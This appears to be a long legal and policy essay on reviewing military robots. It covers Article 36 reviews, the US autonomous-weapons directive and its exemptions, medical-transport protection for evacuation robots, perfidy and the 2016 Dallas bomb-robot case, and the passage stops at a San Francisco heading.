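Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, requires states to review new weapons. A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts "a new weapon, means or method of warfare" must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. More than 170 states have joined the Protocol, including Ukraine and Russia. The United States never ratified it, but has reviewed new weapons as a matter of policy since 1974 (Wood and Hamilton, *Winning by the Rules*, 2026).

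A machine gun is plainly a weapon. "Means of warfare" is broader and includes at least some of the equipment a weapon needs to work, while "method" refers to how soldiers use the weapon. In its 2006 guide to these reviews, the Red Cross interprets all three terms broadly. It says a state should review weapons it buys off the shelf, weapons that are new only to its own forces, and existing weapons modified in a way that alters their function. It is less clear whether the terms cover equipment that hurts nobody by itself, such as a supply robot.

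The reviewer first checks whether a treaty or customary law bans the weapon outright. A robot packed with explosives, parked and set to explode when a person walks past, would probably count as an anti-personnel mine, which most states have agreed not to use. If no specific ban applies, the reviewer asks whether the weapon causes suffering beyond any military need, whether soldiers can aim it at a particular military target and limit its effects, and whether it would do severe and lasting damage to the environment. An ordinary machine gun passes easily, but the question about targets becomes much harder if software does the aiming, because the reviewer needs to know how often the software mistakes a civilian for a soldier, at what range and in what light.

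Reviewers judge a weapon by its normal expected use at the time of the review. Any rifle can be used to murder a prisoner, so a test that counted every possible misuse would fail them all. Ukrainian units already convert supply robots themselves, so a reviewer in Kyiv would have to expect some of the next thousand TerMITs to carry weapons, even though the test seems to favour a robot that normally carries water. Once conversion is routine, it becomes part of normal expected use, and the reviewer can assess it without speculating about what a robot could do in theory.

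The Protocol leaves these reviews to each state. No international body checks them, states don't have to publish them, and only a minority of the parties are known to carry them out regularly. A Ukrainian review might improve how Ukraine uses its robots, but it would give Russia nothing it could verify.

### How countries define what they review

National rules differ in ways that would matter for the brigade's robot. A 2011 US Air Force instruction excluded aircraft and other launch platforms from its definition of a weapon, so its lawyers reviewed the missile but not the aircraft that carried it. Under that definition, a reviewer would ignore an unarmed robot and, if someone mounted a gun on it, might review only the gun. A 2005 Australian defence instruction counted "targeting devices" as weapons. An Australian reviewer would have had good reason to examine a person-detection chip that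 the army bought to help a gunner aim, but little reason to examine the same chip if the army bought it to stop a robot from running people over.

Countries also organise weapons reviews differently. Sweden has had a standing delegation since 1974, which includes medical and technical experts as well as lawyers and can press for a different design or limits on use. In the Netherlands, a committee advises the defence minister. British military lawyers review a weapon at several stages of its procurement, which gives them a better chance of noticing that a project has changed. But all three systems cover equipment that a ministry is buying, so reviewers would not automatically learn that a brigade had mounted a gun on a robot it already owned.

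Under the Red Cross guide, a modified weapon needs a new legal review if its function has changed. This test works well in clear cases. An update that fixes a frozen camera picture doesn't need a review, but one that lets a turret choose its own targets does. The test is less helpful when a developer retrains target-recognition software on new images. The function stays the same, but if the software now mistakes more civilians for soldiers, a weapon that passed its first review might fail a second.

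### The American directive

In the US, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, adds further rules on autonomy. It replaced a 2012 version. Wood and Hamilton distinguish three American processes that people tend to confuse: lawyers assess whether soldiers could use a weapon lawfully, senior officials assess under the directive whether certain autonomous weapons satisfy Pentagon policy, and testers establish what the weapon can do.

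The directive does not apply to unarmed platforms, whether a person drives them or they drive themselves, or to autonomous systems that aren't weapon systems. An American supply robot could therefore cross a battlefield with nobody watching it and not come under the directive, although the Pentagon's system-safety standard would still apply to its software.

This exemption depends on the equipment installed on the robot, although it resembles a standard based on the robot's task. An armed robot therefore stays within the directive even when it is bringing a patient home. However, the directive's glossary doesn't define "unarmed". A robot whose gun is in the depot surely qualifies, but officials would have to decide whether a robot with a mounted gun and no ammunition does.

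The directive defines an autonomous weapon system by what it "can" do, but a semi-autonomous one by what it is "intended" to do. A turret might meet both definitions if it has an autonomous mode that its owners don't plan to use. Senior officials must approve weapons that have both kinds of mode, which should include this turret. But the exemption for semi-autonomous weapons covers those with no mode in which they are "intended to function" autonomously, so an army could argue that a mode it doesn't plan to use doesn't count. Just Security's view that a weapon must be both able and authorised to act alone to count as autonomous would support that argument.

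The software of a semi-autonomous weapon may find, track and identify possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank the ones already selected and determine when to fire, as long as the operator chooses which to attack. The operator may select a specific group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not every tank of a certain model. The gunner of the brigade's robot could therefore probably select the soldiers visible in one trench, but a turret told to shoot anyone who enters a field probably wouldn't count as semi-autonomous.

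All weapons under the directive must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) quotes an American government paper from 2018 that called "appropriate" a flexible term, with no single level of judgment that applies to every situation. People must decide how, when, where and why to use a weapon, but they don't have to control it by hand. The directive therefore doesn't prohibit a robot that finds and shoots people by itself, but officials must approve it.

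### Two approvals and four ways around them

Senior US Defense Department officials must approve an autonomous weapon twice. The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all agree before formal development, which begins once engineers have a preliminary design. They check, among other things, that the design lets commanders exercise judgement, that the weapon will keep to the intended area and time or else stop and ask for more input, and that the department has plans for realistic tests. They also need a preliminary legal review.

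The second approval comes before fielding, when the under secretary for acquisition replaces the research official. By then the reviewers should have evidence instead of plans. They look at test results, training, how well operators understand the controls, and arrangements for detecting changes in the weapon's surroundings, data or use. "Fielding" includes the operational use of prototypes, so an experimental robot used in operations also needs this approval.

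Officials can skip this senior review for four kinds of weapon:

- semi-autonomous weapons;
- supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, by engaging objects and not people;
- supervised weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles, again by engaging only objects;
- weapons that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force to objects, such as jammers.

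Weapons exempt from the senior review must still go through the ordinary legal review and testing. The Department of Defense has to document why a weapon is exempt, before development and again before fielding. In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review.

An ordinary weapon that becomes autonomous through modification needs both approvals unless an exemption covers it. A weapon already approved as autonomous needs them again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it. A change of mission can therefore trigger a new review even if the hardware stays the same. This rule applies only to weapons already approved as autonomous, so it does not cover a supply robot on its first armed mission.

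Outsiders can't easily tell how well these reviews work. Paul Scharre, a researcher on military autonomy, told Breaking Defense in 2023 that the old directive required a review without explaining how to start one, and that the new one explained how. The new directive also added a working group that developers can ask whether their system needs review. But DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that the Pentagon would not discuss the process for any particular weapon. Congress learns more than the public, because the secretary of defense must notify it of waivers and, until the end of 2029, send its defence committees a yearly report on approved and deployed lethal autonomous weapons. The defence act for 2026 also added provisions on legal reviews to the reporting law, according to *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal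 Year 2026, Section 1061*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws.

### One robot at four moments

The directive binds only American forces, so this example uses a hypothetical US Army unit that buys a robot identical to the brigade's as a carrier and later makes three changes to it. The legal review in the table is the American one, but a Ukrainian reviewer applying Article 36 would ask much the same questions.

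| Moment | Legal review | Senior review under the directive | What reviewers may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought as a carrier | Probably none | None, because the platform is unarmed | A mount and wiring that make it easy to add a gun |
| Given person-detection software | Probably none if the software only stops the robot | None, because the platform is still unarmed | The software's later value for aiming |
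| Fitted with a remotely fired gun | Yes, though some lawyers may look only at the gun | None if an operator selects every target | The detection software already on board |
| Given software that selects targets | Yes, because the weapon's function has changed | Two approvals, unless an exemption applies | Later retraining, or a change in what the turret may shoot |

At first, the lack of a review is mostly sensible, because a lawyer has little to decide about a tracked vehicle carrying a water tank. But the manufacturer has already chosen whether to include a turret socket and where its cables run. The first senior approval exists so that officials can influence a weapon's design while it is still cheap to change. If the robot is armed later, they can influence the modification, but the vehicle itself will already be in service.

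Connecting the person-detection software to a weapon is the easiest change to overlook. Suppose the software recognises 99 out of every 100 people in front of the robot and brakes for them. It also brakes for some bushes, which delays the crew by a few seconds. That may be an excellent result for driving. But if someone later connected the software to a gun, the driving tests would be no evidence that it can tell a soldier from a farmer, or a soldier who is fighting from one who is surrendering. The tests would not have measured this, because a robot should brake for all of them.

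Once the unit fits the gun, the exemption for unarmed platforms no longer applies. If the turret tracks targets for a gunner who selects them, it is a semi-autonomous weapon. The unit's superiors must arrange testing, a legal review of the modification and a record of why the senior review isn't needed. Even if the machine gun is an old model, the lawyer should consider the effect of aiming it by video. If the picture reaches the gunner half a second late, a person running at four metres a second has already moved two metres. The lawyer should also check what else is on board, since the robot's detection chip could now be wired to the trigger.

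The fourth moment gets the most scrutiny. The modification adds autonomous targeting to a robot that was already a weapon, so it needs both approvals. The unit can avoid them by having the software propose a target and wait for the gunner to select it. The weapon would then still be semi-autonomous, but changing a setting might be enough to turn it into one that needs three senior officials to agree.

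The exemption for defending unmanned vehicles is a wider loophole. Attack drones destroy many ground robots, so a turret that shoots down approaching drones by itself while an operator watches would be very useful on a supply run. It would fire only at objects, so the directive would let it skip the senior review. Much of the same equipment could fire at people if somebody changed the list of permitted targets. Commanders may not modify an exempt weapon to operate outside its exemption without approval, but no senior official would have examined the turret beforehand. The exemption also requires an operator who can step in before the weapon does unacceptable damage, so it is doubtful that the turret would qualify on a road where jamming regularly cuts the link.

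### Reviewing modules instead of robots

An army with five types of robot, four weapons and three software packages could assemble 60 different armed machines. Reviewing each one separately would take so long that some of the software would be out of date by the end.

A review office could examine the combinations that its army expects to use and approve them as types. For example, it might allow one turret on three kinds of robot, but only with a human gunner and a link whose delay stays below a set limit. A crew could then mount the turret in an afternoon without waiting for a legal review, and only unapproved combinations would need a new one. This fits the standard of normal expected use, since the office would be reviewing conversions it knows will happen. It works less well for improvised weapons, such as a supply robot loaded with explosives, because crews invent them faster than the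 office can list them.

Software changes can also add up. Suppose officials approve a targeting program that mistakes a civilian for a soldier in 2 percent of test cases, and six updates each raise that rate by half a percentage point. No single update looks important, but the error rate has reached 5 percent. The directive's baseline for a modified weapon is the version officials approved, rather than the previous update, so it should catch this drift. But someone has to keep the original test results and repeat the same tests after every update. The directive does require testing of later changes to make sure safety features haven't got worse.

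*Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes that weapons reviews also cover software. It argues that people still picture an autonomous weapon as a drone or missile, when the software that commands many drones may select the targets. The paper would therefore apply the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon system to software too, wherever it runs.

For the brigade's robot, this would move the fourth moment earlier. Reviewers could examine the targeting software before anyone loaded it onto a particular machine, and would have a reason to follow it when a unit copied it to another. The person-detection software would remain outside the definition as long as it only applied the brakes. But CSIS goes too far when it adds that the directive should cover any agent in the military "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction". That phrase includes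 a program that schedules ammunition deliveries and an autopilot that brings a machine-gun crew to its position. Reviewers would soon be reading supply software code and have less time for the programs that pick targets.

Separate reviews of software and hardware also have a drawback, because someone would still have to test the two together. A program may recognise soldiers well through a good thermal camera at 200 metres but badly through a cheap one on a shaking robot.

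### Washington orders a rewrite

The 2023 text of the directive may change. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the secretary of defense 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. The memorandum calls for faster adoption of military AI and for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". It also requires AI systems to be reliable and controllable, and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and correct it when needed. It does not specify what should happen to the exemption for unarmed platforms.

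Two of its other provisions are relevant to robots with several jobs. National security agencies are to share AI technologies so that they can support multiple missions where possible, which would lead software to move from supply work to combat more often. The agencies must also ensure that no company can materially modify an AI system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. That would help weapons reviewers learn of updates they need to assess, provided that whoever approves the updates tells them.

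The deadline was 3 September, but no new directive seems to have become public by early December, and Wood and Hamilton still treated the senior review as a current requirement in their article of 23 September. The public might not hear of a change at once, because the law requires the secretary to notify and explain it to the defence committees within 30 days, not to publish it. There was some reason to expect looser rules. In January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had ordered a policy requiring companies to accept "any lawful use" of the AI models they supply, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

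Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and former Marine, objected to the pace in a letter to Hegseth a week after the memorandum. Gallego (2026) warned that a hasty revision could lead to attacks on American troops, their allies or civilians. He also worried that an enemy might trick a poorly tested weapon into causing such an incident so that the host country would close its bases to American forces. He asked six questions and requested answers by 26 June. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* summarized the letter and remarked that the department had revealed little about how it applies the directive. Like the directive, Gallego's letter starts from systems that are already weapons, and none of his questions concerned machines that start out unarmed.

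### The Senate's version

Congress could take some of these choices away from the Pentagon. On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the defence bill for 2027, which would write the existing review into law. The draft would require that operators be able to supervise an autonomous weapon, intervene and take manual control, and that the weapon record how it selected targets. The Arms Control Association reports that the committee also wants a central collection of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. This might be the best source of evidence on converted robots, if crews reported incidents from both before and after the gun was fitted. The Pentagon's testing office would do much of the extra work, although the department had asked to cut that office's budget by two-thirds.

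A committee draft has no legal force until both chambers pass the same text and the president signs it. Provisions often change or disappear before then.

The committee largely followed a bill by the Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*. Their bill keeps the directive's exception for unarmed platforms almost word for word, but it would require review of "artificial intelligence capabilities" as well as autonomous weapons. That requirement might cover the person-detection software at the second moment, unless officials decided that the exception applied to the software too.

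Under the Coons-Reed bill, each weapon's approval would expire after three years. This is better than an approval with no expiry date because it would force a new review even if nobody had reported a change. But three years is a long time between reviews when a workshop can alter the equipment in a day. The bill would also treat a "substantially similar variant" of an approved weapon as approved, and a robot with a new camera and retrained software might look very similar to the old one but choose different targets.

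Some of the bill's exceptions are broader than the directive's. The directive exempts supervised defensive weapons from the senior review but still requires appropriate human judgment over them. The bill would also exempt them from its general policy and requirements. A supply robot with an automatic anti-drone turret would be subject to fewer rules than it is now, at least under this law. The bill would also let the secretary exempt a weapon that no operator watches continuously, after a review finds it safer and more reliable for its purpose than supervised alternatives. Any congressional defence committee could block that exemption by objecting within 30 days.

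### Lawyers inside the company

Wood and Hamilton think the debate over loosening the rules overlooks testing, the slowest part of the work. For weapons that use machine learning, a developer can produce a new version before testers have finished with the last one. Small changes to the training data can alter the software's behaviour in ways that are hard to detect, so skipping tests to save time is unsafe. A review that starts only when the weapon is ready for use comes late, because the developer then has to repair every version that was built on a defective one.

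Wood and Hamilton propose that the American military and its NATO allies place legal and operational advisers inside defence companies. A company could ask its adviser about a design while engineers were still working on it, so the review would take place during development rather than after it. The advisers would help with the legal review, the senior review and testing, which all use much of the same evidence. The company would decide when to consult them, and Wood and Hamilton stress that the scheme adds no oversight.

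An adviser at the robot's manufacturer might have the most effect at the first moment. Before the company built a thousand vehicles, the adviser could suggest a supply version with no turret socket, or a detection chip with no output that a gun could use. At the second moment, the adviser could point out that the software's braking tests would not justify its use in a weapon. Such advice takes very little effort at that stage, and none of the existing reviews would provide it.

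An adviser who has spent a year helping to design a turret may find it hard to conclude that it is unlawful. The company may also reasonably feel misled if the government rejects a design its own adviser liked. The military could make the review more independent by leaving the final decision to people who never worked with the company. They would still have to examine the evidence themselves, so the process might save less time than Wood and Hamilton hope.

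Letting companies decide when to ask for advice makes the scheme easier to accept but weakens it as a safeguard, because a company with a weak product and a tight deadline has good reasons not to show it to a military lawyer. Hosting an adviser would also be easier for large firms than for the small workshops that make many of the robots and modules in Ukraine. An adviser who visited several small companies could help, but those companies may compete with one another and would want their secrets kept.

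The proposal also places its advisers in companies, where new designs begin, but much of the change to a shared platform happens later. A company's adviser may never learn that a brigade has connected one supplier's detection chip to another's turret. An army could extend the idea by giving each large workshop a lawyer and a test engineer to call before it fits a new combination. They would need authority to stop a conversion, which Wood and Hamilton's company advisers would not have, and enough technical access to see what software the robot was running.

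## Medical missions and the loss of legal protection

Using a supply robot to carry casualties can change its legal status as much as arming it would, even though there is little legal reason to object to fitting it with a stretcher. The law of war forbids attacks on medical vehicles, but an army must use a vehicle only for medical work for as long as it claims this protection.

### What makes a vehicle medical

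Article 35 of the First Geneva Convention of 1949 gives transports of the wounded the same protection as mobile medical units, which Article 19 protects from attack. Article 21 of Additional Protocol I repeats the rule for medical vehicles. Article 8 of the Protocol defines a medical transport as any military or civilian vehicle, vessel or aircraft that is "assigned exclusively to medical transportation" and controlled by a competent authority of a party to the conflict. The definition does not require a driver on board, so a robot can qualify.

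The assignment may be permanent (for an indeterminate period) or temporary. A temporary medical transport must do only medical work throughout a limited period. The Protocol sets no minimum length for that period, so it could be a single morning.

Gillard (2026), in *Addressing the crisis of medical care in armed conflict*, a paper for the London think tank Chatham House, interprets the word "exclusively" strictly. While assigned to medical transport, a vehicle may contain only the wounded and sick, medical staff, and medical equipment or supplies. A robot taking drinking water to healthy soldiers fails this test, as does one carrying shells. Most benign missions therefore have no medical protection, and the enemy may lawfully attack the robot during them as well as during strike missions.

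### A stretcher in the morning, ammunition in the afternoon

Suppose the brigade's medical service takes over the robot at six in the morning, sends it out for a casualty and hands it back at noon. In the afternoon it carries ammunition. The law can protect the robot until noon, and the afternoon's work doesn't cancel that protection in retrospect. Other arrangements are less secure:

| What the robot is doing | Can it be a medical transport? | May it show a red cross? |
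|---|---|---|
| Going out empty for a casualty, under medical assignment | Yes | Yes |
| Bringing the casualty back under the same assignment | Yes | Yes |
| Carrying ammunition after the assignment ends | No | No |
| Carrying a casualty and ammunition together | No | No |
| Taking ammunition out and a casualty back, with no medical assignment | No | No |
| The same return trip, if the medical service takes over the empty robot at the dugout | Arguably | Arguably |

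A robot that takes ammunition forward and brings a casualty back is a lawful target on the way out. On the way back, it has no protection as medical transport unless someone gives it a new, temporary medical assignment. A lawyer could argue that this assignment begins once soldiers have unloaded the last round and a medical officer has taken charge, and Article 8 doesn't rule this out. But the robot may well leave with more ammunition an hour after it returns, and a Russian drone pilot who has followed it since morning will see a supply vehicle driving home.

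Armies often evacuate their wounded on whatever combat vehicle is available. A contributor to Lawfare's *Transatlantic Workshop on International Law and Armed Conflict* considers such vehicles unprotected because they are neither properly marked nor exclusively medical. Their non-medical use is the stronger reason, since an unmarked ambulance keeps its protection.

The patient has his own protection under Article 10 of the Protocol, regardless of what is carrying him. Lawyers disagree about how much this helps him when the enemy attacks the robot rather than him. *Wounded Combatants, Military Medical Personnel, and the Dilemma of Collateral Risk* contrasts the ICRC's 2016 commentary with the Pentagon's 2015 law-of-war manual on whether an attacker must weigh the likely deaths of wounded soldiers against the military gain, as with civilians. The Lawfare contributor calls a wholesale extension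 of the civilian rule unworkable. If the ICRC is right, it would often be hard to justify killing a wounded man to destroy one empty supply robot, but under its critics' view his legal status may not protect him from such an attack.

### How a vehicle loses its protection

Under Article 21 of the First Convention, medical units lose their protection if someone uses them, outside their humanitarian duties, to commit "acts harmful to the enemy". Article 13 of the Protocol has a similar rule for civilian units. Gillard counts any military use as harmful, including moving weapons or able-bodied fighters and passing on the positions of enemy troops. It is not a harmful act if an ambulance happens to block a road while carrying a patient. An armed escort is also allowed, so the K-2 brigade's robot would not have lost any protection it had merely because soldiers walked beside it as it carried wounded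 civilians.

The enemy must give a warning, with a reasonable time limit where appropriate, before treating the protection as lost. If a medical vehicle is carrying weapons along with the wounded but poses no immediate threat, Gillard thinks the enemy should let it finish its journey. That would help a crew that put a crate of ammunition on an ambulance, but not a supply robot that had picked up a casualty, because the robot never had medical status.

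Warnings are rare even for hospitals. Gillard found no report of a warning before attacks on medical facilities in Ukraine. Nobody on board a robot can receive a warning, so it would have to reach an operator many kilometres away through a channel the two armies had agreed on beforehand.

Gillard writes mainly about civilian care. A civilian ambulance that loses its medical protection is still a civilian object, so the enemy may attack it only if it becomes a military objective. The brigade's robot belongs to an army, so it becomes ordinary military equipment if it loses its medical status. Gillard argues that protection should return when the harmful use stops, but repeated misuse may lead the enemy to distrust and search the whole fleet.

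The Protocol lets the staff of civilian medical units carry light individual weapons to defend themselves and their patients. A patient's own rifle may stay with him until someone can hand it in. A machine gun on a remote turret fits neither exception, so a robot armed with one does not count as an ambulance when it collects a casualty on its way back from an attack. An automatic turret that shoots only at drones is harder to classify. The First Convention lets medical staff use arms in defence without specifying light ones, and lawyers dispute how heavy those arms may be. But the exception is for arms that the staff use, and an evacuation robot usually has no staff on board.

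### Medical drones and boats

Casualty-lifting drones face stricter rules. Articles 24 to 31 of the Protocol protect medical aircraft, which include any medical transport by air, but the protection varies with who controls the ground below:

- Over land that its own side holds, a medical aircraft needs no agreement with the enemy.
- In the contact zone, where the forward troops of both sides face each other, it flies at its own risk unless the two sides have agreed on the flight. The enemy must still respect it after recognising it.
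- Over land that the enemy holds, it needs the enemy's prior agreement.

Under Article 28, the aircraft may have no weapons apart from the small arms already described. It may not carry non-medical cargo, collect or transmit intelligence, or carry equipment intended for collecting or transmitting it. Equipment solely for navigation, communication or identification is allowed. A drone lifting a casualty needs a camera to navigate, but if its crew fed the video into the army's Delta software, the drone could be transmitting intelligence. A rescue pilot who reported an enemy mortar crew would break the ban on transmitting intelligence without using any force. Near the front, the drone may not search for the wounded without the enemy's agreement, although it can collect a soldier whose position the crew already knows.

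The Protocol also requires a form of human control unrelated to aiming weapons. Under Article 30, a party may order a medical aircraft to land for inspection if it is flying over ground which that party holds or which neither side clearly controls, and the aircraft must obey. Article 23 lets a warship order a medical boat to stop, and a clear refusal is a harmful act. A helicopter crew can hear such an order directly, but a drone or uncrewed boat needs an operator who listens for it and can carry it out. A machine that travels by itself after losing its link may therefore be unable to comply. Its makers could program it to land or stop on a particular signal, but enemy soldiers would then have a reason to copy that signal and capture it.

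### Who controls the robot's role

The competent authority must control a medical transport when it assigns the vehicle to medical use and throughout the vehicle's operation. For a military vehicle, Gillard identifies this authority as the relevant branch of the armed forces, normally the medical service. She found no examples of how such authorities had exercised this control in wartime.

A driver's radio announcement shouldn't be enough to turn a supply robot into an ambulance. A workable procedure would require a medical officer to record when the assignment starts and someone to check the deck for ammunition, and would forbid any military load until the officer releases the robot. This needn't take long. The inspection matters more than the record, because a forgotten box of grenades would make the record false.

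The operator's status is a separate matter. Rego, in *An Ethical Consideration of Medical Drones in Wartime*, compares someone driving a casualty robot to a stretcher-bearer. Article 25 of the First Geneva Convention protects soldiers specially trained as auxiliary stretcher-bearers if they are doing that work when they come into contact with the enemy or fall into enemy hands. But dropping a bomb from a drone takes much the same skills as delivering a bandage, so captors can't infer an operator's job from his training. An operator who evacuates casualties in the morning and attacks dugouts in the afternoon has a weak claim to protection if the enemy captures him that evening.

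### How an enemy could tell

The red cross, red crescent and red crystal identify medical transports, but the emblem doesn't create the protection, and armies may leave it off. Article 18 of the Protocol requires parties only to try to make their medical vehicles identifiable, and a vehicle needs the competent authority's consent to carry the emblem.

A painted cross on a low, muddy robot is hard to see from a drone, and a thermal camera may not show it. The Protocol's annex also provides for light, radio and electronic signals. *A next generation protective emblem* examines markings that software could recognise, with encryption and authentication to discourage misuse. The "digital emblem" in the ICRC's *IHL's lighthouse* (2026) is for the computer systems of medical and humanitarian organisations, so it would not identify a robot on a road.

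An authenticated radio signal could prove that Ukraine's medical service had issued it and could be set to expire when the robot was due to return to supply work, but it couldn't prove that the robot was carrying no ammunition. It would also reveal the robot's position to anyone listening, including Russian gunners who intended to ignore its protected status.

### When misuse becomes perfidy

Article 38 of the Protocol prohibits improper use of the emblem. If the crew forgets to remove the cross before the robot sets off with ammunition, that is improper use. Deliberately leaving the cross on to get the ammunition through is also improper, and much worse.

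Article 37 prohibits killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by perfidy, which means inviting the enemy to believe that the law protects someone or something, with the intention of betraying that belief. A crew that put a red cross on a robot packed with explosives, drove it up to a Russian dugout and detonated it would clearly violate this rule. Under Article 85, perfidious use of the emblem is a grave breach of the Protocol if it causes death or serious injury. Gillard does not count hiding or moving weapons under the emblem as perfidy, because the deception is not meant to kill or capture anyone.

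Article 37 also lists pretending to be wounded as an example of perfidy, so a crew that hid a bomb beneath a soldier feigning injury would be acting perfidiously if it killed someone this way, even without using a red cross. Covering a robot with branches is lawful, since camouflage doesn't appeal to the enemy's respect for the law.

Ukrainian units use similar robots to carry wounded soldiers and explosives, which makes it hard to trust that a robot is on a medical mission even if nobody disguises an attack as one. A Russian soldier who sees a robot approaching with a shape under a blanket has good reason to fear a bomb. Attacking with an unmarked bomb robot isn't perfidy, but soldiers then take a greater risk if they spare the next robot, which may be carrying a patient.

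### Attacks on evacuation robots in 2026

In an interview reported on 27 August 2026, Maksym Shtrul, who commands a Ukrainian medical company, described an attack on an evacuation robot crossing open ground. Artillery and about 15 small attack drones fired on it, according to Murdoch. In March, a drone had hit the robot that brought a casualty back from near Pokrovsk.

These accounts, both from the Ukrainian side, are good evidence that a medical mission doesn't keep a robot safe, but much weaker evidence that Russian forces knew the mission was medical. Neither account establishes that the robot carried an emblem, had a medical assignment or had a patient on board when it came under fire. Sending 15 drones shows determination, but Russian forces might have sent as many against a robot full of ammunition. Pilots watching live video may have seen a stretcher, but the artillery crews may have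 had only coordinates.

Shtrul said it would be inaccurate to describe Russia as systematically hunting ground robots. In his view, its forces try to hit anything that moves. That makes a deliberate campaign against medical robots less likely, but a pilot who strikes whatever moves still fails to meet the duty to verify targets. To show that an attacker meant to hit an ambulance, investigators would need evidence such as the drone's video and the time soldiers loaded the patient.

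The attacks don't show whether marking robots would help, because nobody has published a comparison of marked and unmarked ones. Shtrul said that ground robots are easier to hide under trees than larger vehicles and give off less heat. Crews might not want to mark them because a conspicuous red cross would make them harder to hide.

### A separate medical fleet

Rego argues that medical drones, including ground robots, should carry the emblem, have only the capabilities needed for aid and rescue, and belong to medical units. He would bar their operators from attacks and reconnaissance. He accepts that sharing machines is efficient, but thinks an army that chooses efficiency should give up special protection. The ICRC makes a similar point about people in its online casebook, explaining that protecting medical staff works on the battlefield only if they form a separate, identifiable group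 that never joins the fighting.

A manufacturer could build the separation into the robot by welding on a stretcher frame and leaving out the turret socket and firing cable. An enemy could see some of these differences from outside, as with bombers converted under arms-control treaties. The design would make mounting a gun slow and obvious. But a frame that holds a 90-kilogram soldier can also hold 90 kilograms of shells or explosives, so the enemy would still have to trust the robot's crew about the cargo.

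Another argument for separate fleets doesn't depend on the enemy. In War on the Rocks' *For Humanity’s Sake, Keep Red Crosses on Medevac Helicopters*, the US Army medical pilot Robert Callahan opposes proposals to arm medical helicopters or merge them with the general fleet. He argues that guns and gunners would take up space, weight and crew that patients need, and that dedicated aircraft spare a commander from choosing between an evacuation and a combat mission. Guns are less of a problem on robots, since a crew can remove the turret before an evacuation. But the concern about competing missions applies fully, because a brigade short of shells will be tempted to send its only free robot to fetch more rather than to evacuate the wounded.

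Medical status also imposes obligations. Article 10 of the Protocol allows no distinction among the wounded except on medical grounds, so the fleet could not refuse a Russian casualty because of his uniform. Rego thinks robots make such refusals harder to excuse, since the army might be risking about $35,000 of equipment instead of the lives of four medics.

The case against dedicated fleets is that an army with too few robots may save more people by sharing them among tasks. Suppose a brigade has ten robots and eight casualties waiting, and each robot can attempt one evacuation that day with a 50 percent chance of success. If the brigade shares all ten, it can send eight and expect to save four people, leaving two robots for supplies. If it uses only six robots reserved for medical work, the emblem would have to raise their success rate to 67 percent to save as many. On a day with three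 casualties, three of the reserved robots would stand idle even if soldiers at the front needed water.

The emblem probably would not have so large an effect in Ukraine, and it could make things worse. After Taliban attacks on medical vehicles and staff in Afghanistan, Danish forces recommended that medical personnel not display it. Gillard reports that armed forces and medical organisations in some recent conflicts have also left it off because they feared it drew fire. These decisions reflect what people on the ground believed, but they do not show how much the emblem changed the risk. Still, it would be reckless to paint crosses on every evacuation robot without first trying it on a few routes.

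A brigade can reserve robots for medical use without marking them. It could place two or three under the medical service, leave off the gun mounts and keep them camouflaged. These robots would be available when a casualty report came in, and would keep their legal protection if the enemy recognised them as medical. Shared robots could help after a large attack, but would have no claim to medical status unless the medical service had properly taken them over. For an army as short of robots as Ukraine's, this arrangement seems better than sharing every robot or banning the supply fleet from evacuations.

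Callahan also suggests making dedicated transport safer by having the ICRC clear medical flights with the other side. The ICRC helped run such a system for ambulances in the West Bank in the early 2000s, passing requests from the Palestine Red Crescent to the Israeli military. The system worked badly at first, had improved by 2004, and later broke down. A robot that takes 12 hours to complete its route would leave plenty of time to arrange clearance by phone, but its crew would have to tell Russian forces where it was going. Callahan accepts that if an enemy kept attacking ambulances, the United States could stop using dedicated ones and evacuate its wounded some other way.

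## Robots and software built for other work and then used for force

Ukraine's army plans for its robots to do several jobs, but other machines were bought for one peaceful job and later used for force, sometimes within hours. Not everyone involved could have refused, because sometimes the buyer decided alone, sometimes elected officials overruled the buyer, and the manufacturer often learned of the new use from news reports.

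### Dallas, 2016

On 7 July 2016 Micah Johnson, an army reservist, shot dead five police officers at a rally in downtown Dallas and then held out in a college building. The police owned a bomb disposal robot. Fortune (2016) reported at the time that it might be one of two models. Soldiers had used both against bombs, but the makers hadn't designed either for attacking people. *Dallas Police Records on Robot Bomb* (Silverman, 2016), based on a journalist's records request, identifies the robot as a Remotec Andros Mark V-A1. Such robots aren't autonomous, as Snopes (2016) pointed out, though some police versions already carry a gun for controlled detonation of bombs.

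The police chief, David Brown, decided to use the robot against Johnson. He later said that negotiations had failed and that he wanted to end the threat to his officers. The police used the robot to detonate a pound of C4 explosive near Johnson, killing him. According to the Texas radio station KFYO, no American police department had used a robot this way before.

Human control of the robot was about as strict as it could be. People chose the target, drove the robot and set off the charge, and Brown, the chief, approved the plan. But he had to decide during an emergency whether a robot that the city had accepted for removing bombs could be used to deliver a bomb.

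No rule on robots followed. In January 2018 a grand jury declined to charge the officers. This was the usual review, since all police shootings in Dallas go to a grand jury, according to CBS News' *Officers Who Killed Dallas Police Ambush Sniper Will Not Face Charges*. The decision did not settle whether police should have such a weapon. Officials withheld the ballistic reports and the transcripts of the negotiations, according to KERA News' *Dallas Officers Who Killed July 7 Gunman Face No Charges* (2018), which makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether the police could have waited.

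### San Francisco, 2022

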